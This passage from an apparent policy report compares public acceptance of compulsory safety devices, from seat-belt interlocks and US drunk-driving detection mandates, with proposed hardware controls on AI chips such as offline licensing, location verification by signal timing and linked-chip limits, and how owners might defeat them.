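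Belt use rose for a different reason, which was state laws requiring it. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered a phase-in of automatic protection, but offered to drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed such laws. Carmakers lobbied hard for them. The states did not reach the threshold in time, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93% of the population. Observed belt use grew from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* gives 91.3% for adults in front seats in 2025.

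In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that force behaviour, including both the interlock and fines for not wearing a belt. Yet within 15 years nearly every state had such a fine. One likely reason is that a driver who risks a fine can still drive away, and most trips end without a ticket. The states also acted one at a time, with publicity, while NHTSA had put the interlock into a whole model year at once.

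The 1974 episode made regulators and carmakers cautious for decades. When the Transportation Research Board reviewed the subject in 2004, no manufacturer was developing an interlock. Ford had instead introduced a chime and flashing light that repeated at intervals for up to five minutes, and early research linked it to a 7% increase in belt use. In interviews with 89 people who wore belts only sometimes, nearly two-thirds called the newer, more persistent reminders acceptable. The board concluded that more intrusive devices are generally less acceptable, except to drivers who always buckle up, since they never trigger them.

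That exception explains much of what happened in 1974. Most drivers did not wear belts, so the interlock got in their way on ordinary trips. A device that stops only drunk drivers would annoy far fewer people, if it rarely made mistakes.

### Section 24220 and the missing detector

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, enacted on 15 November 2021, directs NHTSA to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. Supporters call this provision the HALT Drunk Driving Act. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or both, and it must prevent or limit the vehicle's operation if it detects impairment. It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action by the occupants, so a handset that the driver blows into, as on an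 offender's interlock, would not qualify.

The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule and allowed up to three more years if NHTSA could not write a standard that met the general requirements of vehicle safety law. The agency asked the public for information in January 2024, received more than 3,000 distinct comments and missed the deadline. In *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, Dingell and Lujan (2025), two of the law's supporters in Congress, pressed the agency to act.

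NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains the delay. The agency had found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It has worked with carmakers on breath and touch sensors since 2008. Some states have put a version of the breath sensor in official vehicles, but drivers still have to direct a breath at it. Driver-monitoring cameras are becoming common, but manufacturers mostly design them to detect drowsiness or inattention.

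Even with a good sensor, two problems would remain. Vehicle safety law requires an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA is building a device that imitates a drunk person's breath for this test, but no production car has a passive alcohol sensor to try it on. The agency also has to decide what the car should do when it detects a drunk driver. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly simple, but stopping one in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

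In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. MADD (2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once every car has it.

### How many sober drivers would it stop?

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, according to the survey that NHTSA uses. If a detector checked every trip and stopped one sober driver in 1,000, it would cause about 227 million false lockouts a year, or roughly 620,000 a day.

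NHTSA's own figure is much lower. The agency wrote that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. Multiplying annual trips by a 0.1% error rate gives about ten times the top of that range, and NHTSA does not explain its calculation. The agency may have assumed that errors would occur mainly among drivers who had been drinking but were under the limit, since it worries most about accuracy near the limit. Otherwise, its range would fit a detector that was wrong about once in 10,000 to 100,000 trips.

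The damage also depends on how rare drunk driving is. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, about one for every 1,800 trips. Sober trips are so much more common that even a small error rate on them can produce more false lockouts than correct ones. The table assumes that the device catches every drunk driver and that the typical driver makes three trips a day.

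| Sober drivers wrongly stopped | False lockouts a day | False lockouts a year | Share of all lockouts that are false | How often a sober driver is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.2 million | 2.3 billion | 95% | About once a month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 620,000 | 227 million | 64% | About once a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62,000 | 23 million | 15% | About once in 9 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 2% | About once in 90 years |

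These rates apply to a fleet in which every car has the device. Carmakers would fit it only to new cars, so the totals would start small and grow over many years. The rates are also averages, and errors would probably cluster on particular people and situations, such as a sober driver taking drunk friends home in a car whose sensor samples the cabin air.

A cost-benefit calculation might still favour a detector that wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000. NHTSA puts the cost to society of a road death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year would be worth about $141 billion, or about $620 for each of 227 million false lockouts. Leaving aside the cost of the hardware, the rule's benefits would outweigh its harms if the average false lockout did less than $620 of harm. A five-minute wait would do far less harm than that, but a missed shift or a night stranded in the cold could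 do more.

However, voters would experience the rule through individual cases rather than as an average. Nearly every sober motorist would remember a morning when the car would not start, while few people could name someone the device had saved. In 1974 the interlock more than doubled belt use, but Congress still received angry mail.

### The "kill switch" votes

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", which suggests a government official turning off someone's car remotely. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) rebutted a rumour that this would start in 2027. MADD points out that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or police access to driving data. But the statute leaves the details to NHTSA, which lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it has yet to solve. The agency has not finished the rule, so drivers who distrust it cannot yet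 check what the rule will say.

On 22 January 2026 Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried to bar the government from spending money on the mandate, but his amendment failed by 164 votes to 268 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). Carscoops reports that 160 Republicans and four Democrats voted for it, while 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against. According to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*, opponents of the mandate raised concerns about privacy and due process, while supporters emphasised the lives it would save.

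The mandate did worse in committee. In April, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) proposed repealing Section 24220. In June, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Michael Cloud, Celeste Maloy and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez that denies money for writing the rule and provides instead that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then approved the whole transport and housing bill by 34 votes to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). The bill covers more than $99 billion of spending, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members oppose the device itself.

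Some opponents say the detectors are not ready, which better engineering could fix. Others object in principle, and more accurate detectors would not satisfy them. *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, from Rep. Cloud's office, quotes one of them, the Georgia Republican Andrew Clyde, who argued that the government should never have the authority to take control of Americans' cars.

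Section 24220 remains law, and NHTSA has given no date for a rule. Fix (2026) noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, an opinion column of 24 October, that the agency had issued no regulations. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a repeal bill in February 2025 and was still pushing it in July 2026, citing privacy and cost. CBT News reported in *NHTSA’s controversial ‘Kill Switch’ mandate lives on despite missed deadline, repeal effort* that the bill had not left committee. The June funding ban will take effect only if Congress enacts it. In July the House passed a stopgap bill that would continue existing activities into the new fiscal year, as described in Amendment's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*.

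Congress acted in 1974 against a device that millions of people had already used. This time, a majority of the House voted to keep the requirement for a device that nobody has driven with.

### French breathalysers and school buses

France tried a much weaker universal rule. From July 2012, car drivers had to carry an unused breathalyser so that they could test themselves before setting off, but they did not have to use it, and the rule required no interlock. Shops ran short of kits, critics doubted that the cheap chemical ones were reliable, and the press reported that a campaigner for the rule worked for a manufacturer. The government postponed the planned €11 fine, then dropped it in early 2013 before the police had collected any. The rule remained law without a penalty until the government repealed it in 2020.

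The French failure shows that a device can be unpopular even if it blocks no one. It was unpopular because drivers had to buy something that helped only if they chose to use it, and because people suspected that a manufacturer stood to profit.

France has kept a far stricter device for a narrower group. It required alcohol interlocks in new coaches used for school transport from 2010, and extended the rule to all coaches in September 2015. Finland has required them since August 2011 in vehicles that carry children to school or day care under public contracts. These drivers have not committed an offence, and nearly all are sober. But they drive for a living and carry other people's children, the vehicle's owner pays for the device, and a coach firm can send another vehicle if one will not start, which most private motorists cannot do.

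### What people tell pollsters

Surveys suggest that Americans are more willing to accept interlocks than votes in Congress imply. In the yearly survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research charity of the US motoring association, about four in five drivers supported requiring everyone convicted of drunk driving, including first offenders, to have a device that stops their car from starting if they have been drinking. Roughly two in three supported building technology into all new cars that would stop them from starting when the driver is over the legal limit.

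Support for speed control depends on how strongly the device intervenes. In an IIHS survey published in 2024, more than 60% of American drivers found it acceptable for a car to warn them when they exceed the speed limit, but about half accepted a stiffer accelerator pedal or a system that prevents speeding.

The wording of these questions favours the devices. A person who hears that the car will not start "if the driver is over the limit" pictures a detector that is always right and someone else as the drunk driver. The questions leave out the possibility that a faulty sensor could make that person late for work. The Transportation Research Board showed people belt devices and then interviewed them, because it thought hypothetical questions to people who had never seen such a device would give poor data.

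Approval of a safety measure is also a poor guide to behaviour. Marist Poll cites a 1985 study for carmakers in which 86% of Americans believed that seat belts saved lives but only 41% wore them. Public comments are biased towards opposition, because they come mostly from people with a grievance. Comments on the US lorry speed limiter were overwhelmingly hostile, but they came from people who cared enough to write, many of them probably lorry drivers. Neither surveys nor public comments can predict how the public will react to living with a device.

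### Offenders and everyone else

The common view is that the public accepts compulsory devices for offenders but rejects them for everyone. Recent speeding laws fit the first part of that view. Since 2024, the District of Columbia, Virginia and Washington state have passed laws that let courts or licensing agencies require ISA in the cars of people caught driving at extreme speeds or repeatedly speeding, usually as a way for them to keep driving or get a licence back. Virginia's law took effect in July 2026 and Washington's will follow in 2029. Legislators have found it much easier to require ISA for a few hundred or a few thousand offenders, whom few people want to defend, than it would be to require it for all drivers.

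The public accepts alcohol interlocks for offenders, but many offenders do not, as low installation rates show. Offender programmes survive politically because they inconvenience few people, who get little sympathy and have little influence. Offenders' resistance therefore reduces the programmes' coverage but does little to threaten their political support.

The public has accepted some universal requirements. European lorries have carried speed limiters for three decades, all new EU cars now have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), and nine in ten Americans wear seat belts, which many of their parents refused to do. The EU won acceptance for ISA by letting drivers switch it off, and American belt laws rely on fines. The universal devices that ran into serious trouble either often blocked ordinary people, as the seat-belt interlock did, or threatened to restrict their work, as the American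 lorry limiter did.

A universal safety device can also be delayed without a public revolt. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking standard. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the agency blamed slow technical progress and that a safety group objected. Emergency braking overrides the driver only briefly and only when a crash is imminent.

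Public acceptance of a compulsory device seems to depend more on how often it stops people who have done nothing wrong than on whether it covers everyone. It also helps if the device can be overridden, if the driver has a special responsibility to others, and if there is a fallback when the device fails. This explanation rests on a handful of cases, most of them American, and on inferring legislators' motives from their votes. If it is right, Congress would probably drop a Section 24220 detector that stopped each sober driver once a year, as it dropped the 1974 interlock. Most drivers would never notice a detector that made a mistake once in 100,000 trips, although members of Congress who object to any government control over private cars would still vote against it.

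## Engineering analyses and prototypes of controls in AI chips

AI chips have no equivalent of the road records for vehicles, so researchers have to rely on published designs, a few small prototypes and cost simulations. These show how a chip control would work, how people might defeat it and when it might lock out a lawful user.

### Offline licensing step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) presents a design intended to be the simplest possible version of offline licensing, one that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The regulator keeps a private cryptographic key that creates signatures, and every chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

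A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries its own serial number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file, and any later change to it makes the signature invalid. When the chip starts up, it goes through these steps:

1. The chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, which stops an owner from loading a version without the control.
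2. It looks for a stored licence with a genuine signature, the right chip ID and a serial number higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If it finds none, it shows an error message and does no computing.
4. If it finds one, it records the serial number in a secure element, a part of the chip that outsiders cannot easily alter, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter runs down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

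Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The owner can load several licences in advance so that the chip does not pause between them. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a design could restrict one function, such as memory transfers, instead of halting the whole chip.

Clock cycles measure how long a chip runs, so a licence based on them covers weather forecasting and weapons research alike. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can already count them and he only wanted to switch chips on or off. A regulator could instead meter arithmetic operations, energy or data traffic, and metering several at once would make a falsified reading easier to spot.

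The chip needs a permanent record of the licences it has used, or the owner could load the same one repeatedly. Attackers can rewrite ordinary memory, so Petrie suggests tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. With 100 spare fuses, one for each licence, and a working life of five years, it could accept a new licence about every 18 days. A regulator that wanted to stop the chip in an emergency might then have to wait more than two weeks.

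Chip makers already sell something similar. With Intel On Demand, customers buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions. However, an Intel processor without the licence lacks only optional features, whereas an AI chip without one would not work at all, so its owner would have much more reason to attack the mechanism.

### Who holds the signing key

Petrie leaves open which body should issue licences, but he argues against giving the job to the chip maker, which might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. The chip maker could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved, since it already has the servers. Under an international agreement, several governments could each hold a key, and the chip could require signatures from, say, two-thirds of them.

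The manufacturer would be powerful under any of these arrangements because it signs the firmware that checks the licences. Anyone who stole its signing key, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make altered firmware look genuine.

If the regulator's key leaked, anyone who had it could write unlimited licences for every chip that accepts that key. Requiring several signatures would force a thief to steal several keys, and using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage. Recovery would still be difficult. The manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key, but owners who had the stolen key would have good reason not to install it.

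If the licence issuer's key were destroyed, chips would stop working permanently as their licences ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. For a temporary loss of contact with the issuer, it suggests licences that last for days and an emergency way to deliver new ones, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

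Licences that last only a few days might be too short. The Intoxalock outage took eight days to resolve, and the company reduced its effects by letting service centres extend drivers' deadlines. A licence issuer whose signing system was down could not do this, because on a chip the extension is a signed licence. Owners could hold spare licences, but an owner with two months' supply could also keep computing for two months after the regulator cut them off. Petrie's earlier design addresses stockpiling by requiring owners to prove, through attestation, that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

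### Thousands of locks instead of one

Firmware licensing gives an attacker few targets. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads the lock across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right, and performs it only while the block has an allowance. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this on each chip.

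Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

The extra security makes lawful use easier to disrupt. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day, so a million chips with a thousand blocks each would need 2 billion signed licences daily. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the owner cannot store licences in advance because each must match a random number that the block generates later. If a data centre had a power cut while the issuer was offline, it could not use these chips until the issuer came back online.

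### Finding a chip by timing its replies

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on why officials want to locate chips. Burga says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after the first export.

Timing can partly verify a chip's location by limiting how far it can be from a known point. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal travels both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 km of distance. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the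 landmark.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there cannot answer a Singapore landmark over fibre in less than about 26 ms. A reply in 10 ms therefore rules out Shenzhen, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key. The same arithmetic gives the fastest possible reply for other pairs of places:

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Fastest possible reply from there |
|---|---|---|---|
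| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai, China | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A chip near a border has to reply very quickly to prove which side it is on, so regulators would need more landmarks there. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that several dozen landmarks would cover the world well enough to check for smuggling.

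IAPS tested the idea on real network timings. A signal from a Tokyo data centre took 4.665 ms on average to reach Osaka one way, so a chip that replies with that delay is within 933 km of Osaka and cannot be in China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km. That range covers most of China but also Japan.

### Why a slow reply proves little

The signal from Shanghai to Osaka took about three and a half times as long as the distance requires, even though nobody was trying to slow it down. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Replies from Shanghai to Seoul took about as long as replies from Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

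A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one could come from a chip in a banned country or from one in a permitted country with a poor connection.

This limitation does not help smugglers much, because delaying a reply only makes the chip look further away and cannot make it pass the check. Delays help them more when the system tries to pinpoint a chip than when it only tries to rule out a country. IAPS cites an experiment in which attackers shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved it by about 700 km.

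A chip owner could also speed up replies with a more direct private line, which would avoid the detours of the public internet. Replies still could not travel faster than light does in fibre, so the line would help a smuggler only if the regulator had set a looser threshold to allow for ordinary delays.

Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than fibre. They could in theory cut the shortest reply from Shenzhen to Singapore to about 17 ms, though IAPS doubts that an attacker could manage this in practice. A regulator could adopt the higher speed as a limit that no attacker could beat. But the circle for the Tokyo chip would then grow from 933 km to 1,400 km and include parts of China, so the test would no longer clear it. IAPS's trials suggest that a limit this strict might fail to clear more than half of honest owners' chips.

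Timing also works only when the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track a chip during shipping or storage. It is hard to use in data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security.

### Comparing timing with inspections

In an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, described how his team compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The team judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by timing met all four criteria.

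In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated some of the same methods for effectiveness and for how much they intrude on the chip's owner.

| Method | Meets all CSET criteria | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Intrusion, per Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High | High |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High | Moderate |
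| Video inspection | No | Medium | Moderate |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| Geolocation by timing | Yes | High | Low |
| Geolocation by satellite or network address | No | Not rated | Not rated |

The two teams disagree about asking owners to send chips in. Avellar and Grunewald favour short-notice requests for randomly chosen chips, which the owner would have to deliver to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer has diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 29 has a 95% chance of including a missing one (1 − 0.9²⁹). If the buyer has diverted only 1%, a request for 29 would miss the diversion about three times out of four, and a 95% chance of catching it would take a request for about 300.

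CSET found that mail-in checks are not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or move a serial number from one chip to another, and they want trained staff to look for both. Inspectors on site can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set up dummy servers to show inspectors.

CSET's researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The ranking therefore does not depend on one guess about costs or smuggling rates, but it could still be wrong if the model omits something important, such as smugglers learning to evade the timing check.

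Ranking methods by detections per dollar also favours a cheap method that finds few chips. Suppose timing finds 100 chips for $1 million and inspections find 1,000 for $20 million. Timing costs half as much per chip, but an agency that relied on it alone would find 900 fewer. Feldgoise recommended inspections as a supplement to timing, especially for following up suspicious results, and he said it was impossible to know how much smuggling location checks would deter.

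IAPS estimated that the whole timing network would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite the IAPS report for these figures, although its own total is much lower. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the profits of the companies that would pay it.

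### Limits on how many chips can work together

Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a control could restrict the connections between chips while leaving each chip fully usable. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed such a control in 2024, called the "fixed set". As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer would assemble a pod of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside.

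The slow outside link matters because pods training one model together must repeatedly combine their results. If each exchange carries two terabytes, about the size of a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a link of 100 gigabytes a second would take 20 seconds to send it, and a link of one gigabyte a second would take 33 minutes. Over 10,000 exchanges, the fast link would add just over two days of waiting and the slow one about 230 days.

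An alternative is a cap that a regulator can raise or lower. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips whose identity it can verify, up to the cap. Encrypting traffic between chips would help enforce this, since a chip without the right key could not read the data.

Like a speed limiter on a lorry, a limit on linked chips applies to everyone but affects only extreme use. A small firm running one pod might never notice it. Repairs would be harder, because a pod that accepts only its original chips could not take replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 450 replacements a year, or more than one a day.

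O'Gara and colleagues see two weaknesses. An attacker might be able to connect separate pods by compromising only a few devices rather than every chip. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with much less communication between sites. If they cut the data in each exchange a hundredfold, the 230 days of waiting in the example would shrink to about two. This trend would weaken offline licensing and location verification less, because both apply to each chip wherever it is used.

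### The flexible guarantee processor

Offline licensing, location checks and link limits each enforce one kind of rule. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general device, called a flexHEG, that could enforce many kinds. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, set two conditions for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently destroying the chip. Rule-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

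*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt and sign it. Guarantee processors in different machines could pool their records to prove, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

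In that form the device is only a very discreet tracker. It becomes an interlock if its firmware also stores rules and blocks work that breaks them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a strong enough version would remove the need for location checks, because regulators could rely on the chip's behaviour wherever the chip was.

This flexibility has drawbacks. A buyer would be accepting rules that nobody had written yet. The processor must also keep up with one of the fastest chips in existence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists speed among the processor's basic requirements, along with resistance to an attacker who has already got through the enclosure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published answer on how much the processor would slow the chip, and warned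 that the processor would be a single point of failure.

The sealed enclosure would make it harder to provide the powerful cooling that AI chips need, and technicians could not open it to make repairs. An enclosure that reacts to tampering is also one source of the false alerts that worry O'Gara and colleagues.

### How ready each design is

| Design | Evidence so far | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
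| Location by timing | Rudimentary prototype on H100 chips | About 1 year (Avellar and Grunewald); 2–4 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Written design | Within 1 year (Petrie) |
| Offline licensing in new hardware | Written designs | 2–4 years (Petrie) |
| Limits on linked chips | Concept | Basic design questions still open (O'Gara and colleagues) |
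| Guarantee processor | Design reports | Needs research, as on-chip metering in general does (Ansari) |

Location verification is the furthest along of these controls. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version on the H100, and that NVIDIA has since confirmed it is developing its own. A chip can already prove its identity and answer a message, so most of the remaining work is on the landmark servers and the firmware.

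Blocking mechanisms are much less mature. Ansari assessed 20 hardware controls and placed on-chip metering, the counter that offline licensing relies on, among those that still need research because they lack working prototypes. The H100 already has counters that record operations and data traffic, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. But engineers built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers adapting them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat.

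Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware licence for chips people already own would take three months for a first version and six for a robust one, and could be deployed within a year. Ansari cites a longer estimate for full on-chip mechanisms, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. On that estimate, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

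Owners would still have to install the firmware, which smugglers would not do. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future purchases, but this would influence only owners who expect to buy openly again. CNAS (2024) proposed a similar incentive for manufacturers, under which the government would exempt exported chips from new restrictions if they had an agreed set of security features. It also called for public funding of the research, which suggests that it did not consider the technology ready.

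Many of these estimates come from a small group of people who favour the controls. Petrie is one of O'Gara's co-authors, and Onni Aarne co-wrote the IAPS paper on location, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and the flexHEG reports. They give detailed technical arguments and list many weaknesses themselves, but designers tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Petrie recommended that researchers with no ties to the chip makers attack his firmware design before anyone deploys it.

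### Can an owner defeat the chip?

The user of an alcohol interlock is usually one person with little technical skill, whereas the owner of a smuggled AI cluster may have a staff of engineers and a great deal of money. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders, but with controls on AI chips the user may be the attacker and has physical access to the hardware.

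Firmware is the easier target. The start-up check confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Chips therefore need rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and blocks old versions. But Petrie acknowledges that owners who never install the corrected version could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely. A regulator could withhold licences from those owners, but this would not work if the flaw let the chip run without a licence.

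Petrie concluded that firmware licensing might work on the H100 because NVIDIA's documents state that the chip has rollback protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that this protection is probably too weak and that new chips may be necessary. If so, firmware could not secure H100s that owners already have, and the one-year estimate would not apply to them.

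Sealed hardware is harder to defeat, but people with physical access have breached it before. For location checks, the worst breach is one that lets an attacker copy a chip's private key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, which is much harder.

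The designers' main reply is that a physical attack must be repeated on each chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000. If finding a flaw in shared firmware cost $10 million, that would add $1,000 to the price of each chip when spread over 10,000 chips, and using the flaw on more chips would cost almost nothing extra. A physical bypass costing $10,000 would add a third to the price of every chip. Petrie therefore puts the most effort into blocking attacks that work on thousands of chips at once.

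Cost alone may not stop the adversary he has in mind, a secret project with $1 billion. It could buy 10,000 chips for $300 million and have $70,000 per chip left for everything else. The defence would then depend on how much time and rare skill each bypass took, and on how many chips the attempts ruined.

Others argue that the seal need not be perfect. Ansari suggests the standard that inspectors apply to nuclear material, where a seal must reveal tampering but need not prevent it. This works only if someone inspects the seal, which a government can require at a registered data centre but not at a hidden one. IAPS makes a similar argument for location checks, comparing them to a spam filter, which is useful even though it lets some spam through.

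O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much they would spend and whether they mind being caught. Most chip controls would probably restrain a company that fears prosecution. An organised smuggler would have to work harder to get around them and might make mistakes. A government that did not care about discovery could assign its best laboratories to defeating the controls, and no published test shows that any of these designs would withstand such an attack.

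### Can someone else use the lock?

A device that can stop a chip also gives power to whoever controls it. Buyers may fear that a foreign government or a thief could switch off their data centres, or that the security hardware hides a back door. Precedents make these fears hard to dismiss. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

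One proposal is to use open designs that outside experts can inspect, or a joint design in which every country can demand a reason for each choice. Rival blocs could also each build a guarantee processor and put both in the same unit, which would lock if their outputs differed. That would protect each side from the other's back doors, but a fault in either processor would stop the chip. The enclosure is harder to agree on, because the design of physical defences is a less established science than cryptography and is hard to verify by mathematical proof.

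Location checks raise less of this concern because they do not switch anything off. Critics have still compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in back door for the US government. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund replies that under the location-tracking bill before Congress, the companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That answers the worry about surveillance while the chip only reports its location, but if the manufacturer later linked the check to a lock, a wrong estimate or a hacked landmark could shut down a lawful data centre.

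## Controls on AI chips already in use: case reports and trade records

In 2021 NVIDIA built a limit on cryptocurrency mining speed into some of its graphics cards, but within about 15 months miners could get nearly all the lost speed back. Today's controls on AI chips consist of export rules and tracking software, and the evidence on them comes from indictments, customs figures and company statements.

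### The mining limiter

Cryptocurrency miners do repetitive calculations in return for newly issued coins. In early 2021, miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Games would still run at full speed, and NVIDIA would sell miners a separate line of processors.

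The card went on sale on 25 February. In mid-March NVIDIA released a test version of the card's driver (the software that operates it) that accidentally removed the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May NVIDIA began adding the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards that it had previously sold without one.

By August 2021, independent mining software could run the limited cards at about 70% of full speed, up from about 50%. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most models. A miner who always ran the best available software would have averaged about 65% of full speed from May 2021 to May 2022 ((3 × 50 + 9 × 70) ÷ 12), so the limiter would have reduced his output by about a third that year and by almost nothing afterward.

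NVIDIA wanted the limiter to leave more cards for gamers, but there is little sign that it did. Prices stayed far above the recommended level through 2021 and came down in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices also fell. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which removed the reason to defeat the limiter.

NVIDIA sold the same models with and without the limiter, so testers could measure how much speed it removed. The tests did not measure how many owners used the unlocking software.

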